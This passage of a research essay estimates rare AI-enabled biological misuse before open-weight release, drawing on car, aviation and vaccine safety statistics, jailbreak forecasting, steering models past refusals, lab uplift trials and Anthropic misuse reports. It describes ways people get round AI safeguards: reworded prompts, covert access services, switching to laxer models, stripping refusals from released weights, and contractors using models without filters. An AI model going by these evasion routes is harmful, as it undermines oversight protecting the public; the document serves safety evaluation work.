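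In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently checked the comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 0.32 times that of human drivers (95 percent interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which explains part of the difference in injuries.

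Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes, but at the human rate in those areas, 50 million miles would produce only about 1.1. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had none about a third of the time. Waymo does not report deaths separately and acknowledges that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Over its 271 million miles, there would be about three deaths at the rate in the RAND study, or about six cars involved in fatal crashes at the local rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, so the conclusion depends on the choice of benchmark as well as on the count.

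The record also includes at least one death, so the calculation for a record with no deaths no longer applies. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes and describes one in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a turning Waymo, was thrown into the path of another car, and died in hospital. Waymo may not have been at fault, but the human benchmarks also count crashes regardless of fault. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that the overall safety comparison is still unsettled. That view is reasonable for deaths but hard to defend for injuries in the cities where Waymo operates.

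Evidence about driverless cars' safety came first for the more frequent kinds of harm. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) was the first study of a driverless service to draw statistical conclusions about serious injuries, after 56.7 million miles. Nearly five times that distance has not been enough to draw such conclusions about deaths. Observing a hosted AI model should likewise produce evidence about frequent kinds of misuse before evidence about rare catastrophic ones.

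Waymo collected most of these miles by carrying paying passengers. Test-driving before launch could never have produced as many. The risk was limited because a company can take a robotaxi fleet off the road. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model, but it can't withdraw weights it has published.

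### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft engineers ran into the limits of testing decades earlier. A common target for flight-critical systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing that a system meets this target with 95 percent confidence takes about 3 billion hours of testing without such a failure, or around 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years.

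In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that redundancy does not make it feasible to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Separate teams can write several versions of a program, which then vote on the output. If each version fails rarely and the failures are independent, multiplying their failure rates gives a tiny number. But several versions may fail on the same difficult input, and showing that they almost never do would take about as much testing as demonstrating the low failure rate directly. An AI developer that multiplies the failure rates of a model's refusals, a separate filter and its account monitoring faces the same problem, because these safeguards may also fail together.

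Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through Bayes' rule. Suppose an assessor starts with no idea of the failure rate and gives every possible rate equal weight. After a time t without failures, the weight on each rate has shrunk in proportion to exp(−rate × t), so the high rates have lost most of theirs. Averaging the chance of surviving a further time s over the remaining weights gives:

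probability of no failure during the next s = t / (t + s)

A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another year without failing. Six months of hosting without a failure would give a one-in-three chance of no failures in the following year and less than a 5 percent chance of none in the following decade. Reaching 99 percent confidence in a decade without failures would take 990 years of observation without one.

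These figures are bleak partly because they assume the assessor starts out knowing nothing about the system. Engineers normally know a good deal about how a system was built, and Littlewood and Strigini concluded that claims of very high reliability would have to draw on such knowledge, although it too has limits.

### Adding a quiet period to earlier confidence

The main criticism of the RAND study is that it ignores everything about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list message by one of the researchers who re-examined the problem at City, University of London, makes this criticism, arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without "abundant precautions to support pre-operation confidence in ..." The more realistic question is how much driving adds to that confidence.

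Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, answered it with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and when testing produces few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, as the previous section showed. The conservative method needs only a partial prior. For example, an engineer might be 90 percent confident, from simulations and checks on the emergency-stop system, that the failure rate is below some target, and have no view beyond that. Infinitely many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the vehicle's safety after the test.

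Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove what that worst case looks like. For a record without failures, it puts all the engineer's confidence exactly at the target, the highest rate that the statement allows. It puts all the doubt just above the rate that the engineer wants to rule out, where a quiet record does least to reduce it. For rare events, this gives:

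confidence after the test = θ × exp(−ε × n) / [θ × exp(−ε × n) + (1 − θ) × exp(−p × n)]

Here θ is the confidence beforehand, ε is the target rate, p is the rate to rule out, and n is the exposure. The table applies the formula to two claims at 95 percent confidence. For cars, the claim is a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, and the target is a rate 100 times lower. For misuse, the claim is fewer than one attempt a year, and the target is one attempt a century.

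| Confidence beforehand that the target is met | Miles without a death | Time without an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5.2 years |
| 50% | 273 million | 3.0 years |
| 90% | 69 million | 9 months |

The misuse column uses the same two rates as the Bayesian example in the previous section. Although the true rate could be anything, considering only these two gives the most cautious reading of the evidence for someone who is 50 percent confident that the rate is at most one a century and wants to rule out one a year.

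A nine-month window could thus be long enough for someone with good grounds for 90 percent confidence, but those grounds are hard to find. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. Models with new biological abilities lack the histories that aviation and nuclear power have, so the confidence would have to come from red-teaming and measurements of uplift. The City researcher also concedes in the message that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence afterwards depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

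#### Changes during the test

The formula assumes the product and its surroundings stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 guide to writing safety arguments, requires the tests to be run on the same version of the software that the claim covers. Developers of hosted models often change the model, its instructions or its filters after launch. Only the months in which users had the exact weights the developer plans to publish count directly as evidence.

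It also assumes that failures occur independently. Understanding AI reports that in April 2026 the robotaxis of the Chinese service Apollo Go suddenly stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and that several crashes seem to have followed. Millions of uneventful miles by separate cars provide little evidence about a fault that affects the whole fleet at once, and a new jailbreak poses the same problem for a hosted model.

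A falling trend cannot replace a long record. Zhao and colleagues modelled 51 months of Waymo's "disengagements", when a human driver took over from the software. In their later paper, they accept such trends as a planning tool but argue against basing safety decisions on them. A developer whose monitors flag fewer accounts each month should be equally careful, because the decline may mean either that users have become less dangerous or that they have become better at avoiding the monitors.

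In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study logs that record a failure but not its type. They find that assessors who try to use such logs conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their example is a safety monitor that can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking in an emergency. For a hosted model, "four monitoring errors" could mean four novelists wrongly flagged or four weapons projects missed, so the developer should record the type of each error.

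### A side effect that the trials could not distinguish from chance

RotaShield, an oral vaccine against rotavirus, is a well-documented case in medicine of a rare harm that surfaced only after release. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants, and the US Food and Drug Administration licensed the vaccine in August 1998. In trials before licensing, 10,054 infants received the vaccine and 4,633 received a placebo. Five vaccinated infants and one in the placebo group developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another.

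The problem had occurred in the trials, but nobody could tell from the results that the vaccine was causing it. About twice as many infants received the vaccine as did not, so even a harmless vaccine would have led to a split in cases at least this uneven about 39 percent of the time.

By 7 July 1999, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception in infants given the RotaShield vaccine. Nine days later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending use of the vaccine. By then it had been on the market for ten and a half months, and doctors had given about 1.5 million doses.

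Even then, the total was not alarming by itself. The CDC calculated that 14 to 16 infants would have developed the condition by chance in the week after a dose, and fewer such cases had been reported. But the reporting system receives only some of the real cases, and most of the reported ones had followed soon after a first dose, which was enough reason to pause and investigate.

Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine*, compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not, across 19 states. The risk was about 22 times higher three to 14 days after the first dose. They estimated one additional case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer had already withdrawn the vaccine in October 1999. The main trials of its two successors each enrolled more than 60,000 infants.

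At a risk of about one in 10,000, the original trials would have contained roughly one extra case. The danger was easier to detect once more people had received the vaccine, because illness followed the dose after a short, regular delay and medical records showed who had been vaccinated and when. Investigators of a weapons plot have no such delay or records to work from.

### Checking the data as they arrive

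Regulators do not want to wait until the end of a long study to learn that a vaccine harms children, but frequent checks make false alarms more likely. Suppose a team tests for an excess after every reported case and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time. Even if the vaccine is harmless, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches about 14 percent by the time the team would expect two cases from other causes.

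Sequential methods set a stricter threshold, so that the risk of a false alarm is 5 percent over the whole period of monitoring. The classic version, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares the hypothesis of no increase with that of an increase whose size the team chooses in advance, such as a doubling. A poor choice can delay the alarm. *A Maximized Sequential Probability Ratio Test for Drug and Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (Kulldorff et al., 2011) introduced a method called MaxSPRT that removes this choice. At each check, it uses the increase that best fits the data so far.

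If the team has seen c cases and expected μ, the best-fitting increase is c/μ. When c is larger than μ, the method calculates:

strength of evidence = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

The test statistic is the logarithm of how much more likely the data are with the best-fitting increase than with none. If monitoring ends once the team expects ten background cases, the alarm threshold is about 3.47. Five cases would trigger the alarm when the team expected one, as would 20 when it expected ten. A single check at the end would need only 16 cases, as in the previous section's calculation of a doubling, but the team needs the higher threshold to be able to stop early.

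The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network that links vaccination and medical records, has used MaxSPRT to check new vaccines weekly. A model developer could similarly track a precursor of misuse that has a measurable background rate, such as the number of accounts its monitors flag for sustained research on dangerous pathogens. If that number jumped after a new model came out, the developer would know within weeks and could extend the window or cancel the release.

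Reaching the end of the window without an alarm is weaker evidence, because MaxSPRT usually misses a doubling of the event rate when the team expects few cases, as the power figures in the previous section show. The team also cannot use MaxSPRT to set a useful threshold for an event whose background rate nobody knows.

### Where misuse differs

People planning an attack can look for a model's weaknesses, try many prompts, share one that works and move to another provider when a host bans them. Cars and medicines don't face this kind of adaptation, since pedestrians do not study a car's software to learn when it will fail to brake, and an infant's bowel does not react differently because doctors are watching. The rate of misuse may also change as soon as the developer responds to it, because a new filter, unlike a safer braking system, gives attackers a reason to look for a way around it.

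Also, nobody knows how many groups would build a biological weapon if a model made it feasible. By contrast, Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, and the CDC had a good estimate of the number of doses. After six months with no observed attempts, the upper bound of six attempts a year is 1.2 a year per group if five such groups used the model, and 0.012 if 500 did. The developer would need this rate per group to predict what happens when release brings in new groups, but cannot calculate it.

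Intervening also removes some of the evidence. Salako and Muhammad note that when a safety monitor makes a car brake and nothing bad happens, this does not show braking was necessary. Engineers can replay the recorded scene in a simulator to estimate what the car would have hit without braking. A host that bans a suspicious account has no comparable way to find out whether the user was a curious student or would have attempted an attack.

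## Experiments that estimate rare misuse without waiting for it

Before a model has any outside users, its developer can test how it would respond to real attackers. The developer can send it dangerous requests and count the harmful answers, or give it to volunteers and see whether they complete laboratory work that volunteers without it can't. These experiments measure performance rather than observed use.

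### How often a model gives a harmful answer

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the next try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A developer can estimate this by sending the same query many times. The developer can also calculate the chance of one specific harmful sentence directly, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next word.

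Elicitation probabilities make a failed test more informative. If 100 jailbreaks fail once each, the rule of three gives only an upper bound of 3 percent on the success rate. The elicitation probabilities also show how close each jailbreak came to working.

At scale, most of the risk usually comes from a few queries. Suppose 999 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and one has a chance of one in ten. That one query accounts for about 99 percent of the expected harmful answers. A larger batch will probably contain a query that works even better, so a test of 1,000 queries understates the worst that 100,000 will produce. Jones and colleagues estimate by how much:

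1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. For a common family of distributions, extreme-value theory (the statistics of record floods and similar extremes) predicts that these points lie close to a straight line.
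4. Fit the line and extend it to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after launch. Converting that score back into a probability gives the forecast for the most effective query.

For example, suppose the best query in a test of 1,000 works 1 percent of the time and the tenth best works 0.1 percent of the time. A line through just those two points predicts that the best of 10,000 queries will work about 5 percent of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 13 percent.

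The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried the method on requests for instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample sizes, 72 percent were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

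The forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method was too low 72 percent of the time. It fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine its forecast for extreme ones.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when users send each query once. This chance can be high even if no single query reliably produces a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. Their forecasts of this chance from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, about a factor of 20.

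Most of these experiments measured the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword, which takes less compute than judging whole answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best query would work more than half the time.

The largest assumption is that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. The method can forecast what happens when people send many more queries of the same kind, but not what happens when someone invents a new kind of jailbreak. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small beta test, but concede that attackers may adapt. An observation window would be a good source of realistic queries, although it would include none from people who are waiting for the weights to be released.

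### Making rare answers frequent enough to count

The forecast can be no more accurate than the elicitation probabilities it uses. If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a developer must run it about 30,000 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing one, but testers often sample each query only once.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a single try can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five fairly small open-weight models. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

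| Model | Single most likely answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes too much computation for routine use, so the researchers used importance sampling, an old technique for studying rare events. They sampled from a different model, called the proposal model, which often gives harmful answers. Each harmful answer is then weighted by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the proposal model's probability. Suppose the proposal model gives a certain harmful answer half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give it. Each occurrence then counts as 1/5,000, so the estimate for the original model is one in 10,000. A few hundred samples from the proposal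 model are enough to see that answer many times.

The proposal model has to be unsafe but otherwise similar to the original. If it writes harmful answers that the original would almost never write, the estimate depends on a few samples with very large weights. Angell and colleagues make the proposal model by activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push it away from refusing. They can also blend the steered model's word choices with the original's, or steer only the first few words of the answer. They search over these settings for the combination that gives the most stable estimates.

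The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison excluded queries for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so the method's lowest estimates, some below one in a billion, are much harder to check.

Small changes in wording greatly affected the chance of a harmful answer. Another model, Grok-3, reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around any safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about one in eight million to 28 percent. A developer who had tested only the original wording would have considered the question harmless. This part of the study excludes four questions related to biosecurity because Grok-3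 refused to reword them.

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30 percent of the reworded queries to forecast the worst of the remaining 70 percent, with good accuracy. The two methods can therefore be used together. Importance sampling estimates the probabilities, and extreme-value theory extends them to more queries.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique from statistical physics that needs only the model's outputs. Outside researchers could therefore apply it through an API, whereas Angell and colleagues' method needs the weights. Dorman's team studied how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Their program cuts a finished story at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the change by a rule that favours harder text. It repeats this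 many times, varying how strongly the rule favours harder text, and a calculation then removes the effect of that bias.

With about the same amount of generated text, this method reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling of about four million stories could. The lowest estimates are probably right only to within an order of magnitude, because doubling the length of the runs changed some of them by almost their full value. Applying the method to dangerous content instead of readability would also be difficult. Text can become gradually harder to read, but there may be no partly dangerous answers to guide the search towards one that contains a working laboratory protocol. Dorman and colleagues suggest finding a smoother measure that tracks the property of interest.

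The version of the model that the developer tests matters for a decision about open weights. Estimates for the model with its refusals intact indicate how often a determined user of the hosted service would have got a dangerous answer, which helps to interpret a period of hosting with no observed misuse. They are a poor guide to what happens after release, when users can train the refusals away and the chance of getting an answer may approach 100 percent. The remaining protection would then be that the answers might not be good enough to help anyone.

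### Whether the help works in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this question so far, run for the non-profit Active Site. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. A random half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, so the trial is more relevant to open-weight models than to an ordinary hosted service.

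The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by three quarters.

Some results suggest that the AI helped on individual steps. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model fitted after the trial gave an estimated 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62).

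#### Too few completions

The trial had much the same problem as an observation window. The precision of its comparison depended on the number of completions, and its 153 participants produced only nine. The researchers had planned for far more completions. Superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and subject experts also expected more, predicting completion rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it.

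The table shows how likely a trial of this size is to detect various improvements. The first three rows come from Hong and colleagues, and the last from a standard approximation.

| Completion rate without AI | Completion rate with AI | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (planned) | 40.4% | 90% |
| 6.6% (observed) | 12% (twice the odds) | 36% |
| 6.6% | 17% (three times the odds) | 73% |
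| 6.6% | 33% (five times the rate) | over 99% |

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, the trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as it had.

The trial is still informative, because it excludes a fivefold improvement for these novices, tasks and models. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should choose the smallest improvement that would worry them, such as fivefold, and plan for at least 95 percent power to detect it. The trial was large enough by that standard. Instead of reporting "no significant difference", Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend using equivalence tests to check whether the data rule out any effect larger than a chosen limit. The trial passes with a limit of fivefold but fails with a limit of twofold. Doubling the chance of a catastrophe would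 be serious, so researchers should justify their choice of limit more fully than they usually do.

Earlier trials were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two laboratory studies from 2025 with eight and ten participants. The larger one had five people in each group. If nobody succeeds without AI, at least four of the five people with AI must succeed for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level to find a difference. If a model raised the success rate from zero to 50 percent, the test would detect the difference only 19 percent of the time.

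A developer that cannot measure a success rate precisely can still compare its model with those already available. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the biological risk of the company's first open-weight model as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. Meeting that standard is easier than showing that the model gives no useful help, and the standard loosens as other developers release stronger models.

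#### Bad advice or clumsy hands

Computer-based trials have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also attempted. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

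One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire only by practice. This fits the Active Site trial, in which participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. If tacit knowledge were the whole explanation, better models would not help novices much.

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND reread the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, and found evidence that hands-on skill was not the main obstacle. Before assembling the DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection, which can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered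 several pieces and then used the wrong ones, and the models had often given wrong advice about the choice. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies to models from mid-2025, and a developer releasing a stronger one today has no comparable figure. The trial may also differ from real attacks in other ways. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but an attacker might have years to practise and could be an expert.

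Repeating the trial for every model would be slow. According to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and helped run the study, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about every six months and using cheaper benchmarks in between, but only for releases that a company can reverse, which excludes open weights. This is a good reason to run a trial during the observation window. The eight weeks of laboratory work would fit into a six-month window if preparation began well beforehand.

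### From success rates to attacks

The expected number of successful attacks in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Observing the service puts an upper bound on the number of attempts, and experiments help estimate the chance of success. Suppose experiments showed that at most one attempt in 1,000 would succeed with the model's help. Six months without an attempt gives an upper bound of six attempts a year, if someone would have recognised every attempt. Together, these figures limit successful attacks to 0.006 a year, or about one in 170 years. That is six times the limit of one in 1,000 years used earlier, while the bound from waiting for attacks alone was 6,000 times that limit.

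No trial has come close to establishing a success rate as low as one in 1,000. By the rule of three, that would take about 3,000 volunteers with no completions. In the Active Site trial, about one in 17 volunteers completed the core tasks. Those tasks are only part of what a weapon would require, so the real chance of success is lower by an unknown amount.

Experiments also cannot measure how many people will try, so even a perfect measurement of uplift is not enough to predict the number of attacks. If the model raises the chance of success from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, it adds an average of one successful attack per 1,000 years when there is one attempt a year, and one per decade when there are 100. The number of attempts may also change once the weights are public, because people who would have given up may decide that an attack has become feasible.

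For now, estimating risk from uplift depends on judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The participants predicted the results of the Active Site trial, then updated their views on biological risk after learning them. According to METR, the outcome surprised most of the experts and superforecasters, and several lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. No trial of this kind can check those estimates, because researchers assign the task instead of leaving volunteers to decide whether to attempt it.

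## What providers find in their own traffic

Experiments cannot show how many people will try to misuse a model, so a developer has to look for them among its users. AI companies regularly publish reports on the misuse of their services, mostly about hacking, fraud and propaganda. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a section on biology in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). As far as the company knows, this was the first time any private company had publicly shared evidence that people may have misused its platform to develop biological weapons.

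### Five cases from Anthropic

The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In each of the five biological cases, scientists used Claude for "dual-use" research, which could lead to a medicine or vaccine but could also support a weapon.

| Research | What the users wanted from Claude | What the safety classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | Help with a grant application, and later with editing research papers | Blocked the application but not the later editing |
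| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Weeks of help with study design, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | A complete grant application, which the model Opus 5 drafted in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Venoms, with painkillers as the stated goal | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them | Left it largely unimpeded |
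| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Computational design and quarterly progress reports | Left it largely unimpeded |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked the grant application. The researchers appeared from the text to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit material from the same research, and Anthropic inferred from this that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

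In the bird flu case, one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, and the data suggested that the research group probably had the virus itself. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited because the older models involved gave mostly clerical help and cannot do expert biology. Anthropic does not claim this about Opus 5, which wrote the orthopoxvirus application from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan.

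Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. It does not say how many accounts or conversations it searched, so readers cannot calculate a rate.

Anthropic writes of the people in the five cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld the names of the institutions, countries and specific agents, partly to protect the scientists. It concludes that state-linked groups are covertly using Claude for dual-use research, but not that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, was more alarmed. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he called the findings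 "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who objected that nobody can verify what Anthropic says. The objection is fair because, although Anthropic has good reasons to withhold the details, outsiders cannot judge without them whether Weber's reading or Anthropic's is closer to the truth.

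The report contains no confirmed weapons attempt and an unknown number of ambiguous research projects. Four of the five cases date from May 2026. Misuse may have peaked that month, but it is equally possible that investigators followed one lead to the next.

### Why the cases are hard to count

An investigator who reads every message may still be unable to tell whether a user means harm. The orthopoxvirus project aimed to find a gene whose removal weakens the virus. Knowing that gene would also help someone who wanted to preserve its function or transfer it to another virus. Even an honest answer from the scientist might not settle the question. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

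Users who state a malicious purpose are easier to recognise, but Anthropic regards such openness as a sign that the user is not very sophisticated. Counting only these users would therefore miss many of the most capable malicious ones. Widening the count to all dual-use research would bring in mostly legitimate scientists.

A second difficulty is that some conversations leave no record. Business customers have good reasons to want their data deleted immediately, and some contracts promise this. Anthropic found that part of the traffic in the chikungunya case had gone through such arrangements. When it launched Fable 5, its most capable general model, in June 2026, it began requiring 30 days' retention for all traffic on models of that class, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that eligible customers can now use the current version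 without retention until a new system for monitoring data stored on their own infrastructure is ready.

The company deletes the data after thirty days in almost all cases, so it may never see a year-long weapons project as a whole unless something in the project raises suspicion early.

When one model refuses, users can also turn to another. The bird flu researcher used weaker Claude models, and the service in the chikungunya case sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model with looser safeguards. The same happens outside biology. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes people who use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Each provider then sees only part of the activity, and that part may not look serious on its own.

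A hosted model with strict safeguards may have a clean record because those safeguards drove dangerous users to other models. Once its weights are public and someone has removed the safeguards, those users have a reason to come back, especially if the model is more capable than the one they settled for.

### The missing Fable and Mythos cases

Anthropic reports that only one of its misuse cases involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. That case was illicit distillation, in which someone covertly collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model. The report covers nine months, but the two models had been available for only part of that time.

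The first of them, Mythos Preview, went to roughly 50 partner organisations in early April 2026. About 150 more were due to join in June if they met security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. These partners look for flaws in important software, and are unlikely to include a group that wants to build a biological weapon.

Fable 5 was the first such model open to the general public. It launched on 9 June, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone three days later because the US government had applied export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it returned on 1 July, and most subscribers would need extra usage credits after 7 July. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes its adoption as relatively low. The next version, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September, just after the period covered (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models,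 cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

The public had therefore been able to use Fable 5 for about 65 days by the end of August. By the rule of three, no events in 65 days gives an upper bound of about 17 a year. The five biology cases on Anthropic's other models came to light over about 274 days. If cases had come to light on Fable at those models' combined rate, the expected number in 65 days would have been about 1.2, and the chance of seeing none would have been 30 percent. That chance would be higher if cases tend to surface in clusters, as the four from May suggest.

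Even this calculation gives the zero too much weight, because Fable answered very few biology questions. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries at launch and had a less capable Opus model answer them instead. An update in August let Fable answer many more everyday health and educational questions, but it still passed virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus. If a Fable user had got help with a dangerous virus, the answer would most likely have come from Opus and been counted as misuse of that model, so Fable had almost no effective exposure to the kind of misuse that matters most here.

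The zero also depends on what Anthropic counts. The company describes its cases as examples of the most notable activity it found and includes only activity it had already disrupted, so anything still under investigation at the end of August would be missing. The report also leaves out an incident from April 2026, when an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to use models beyond their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), they had unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for roughly two weeks, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology.

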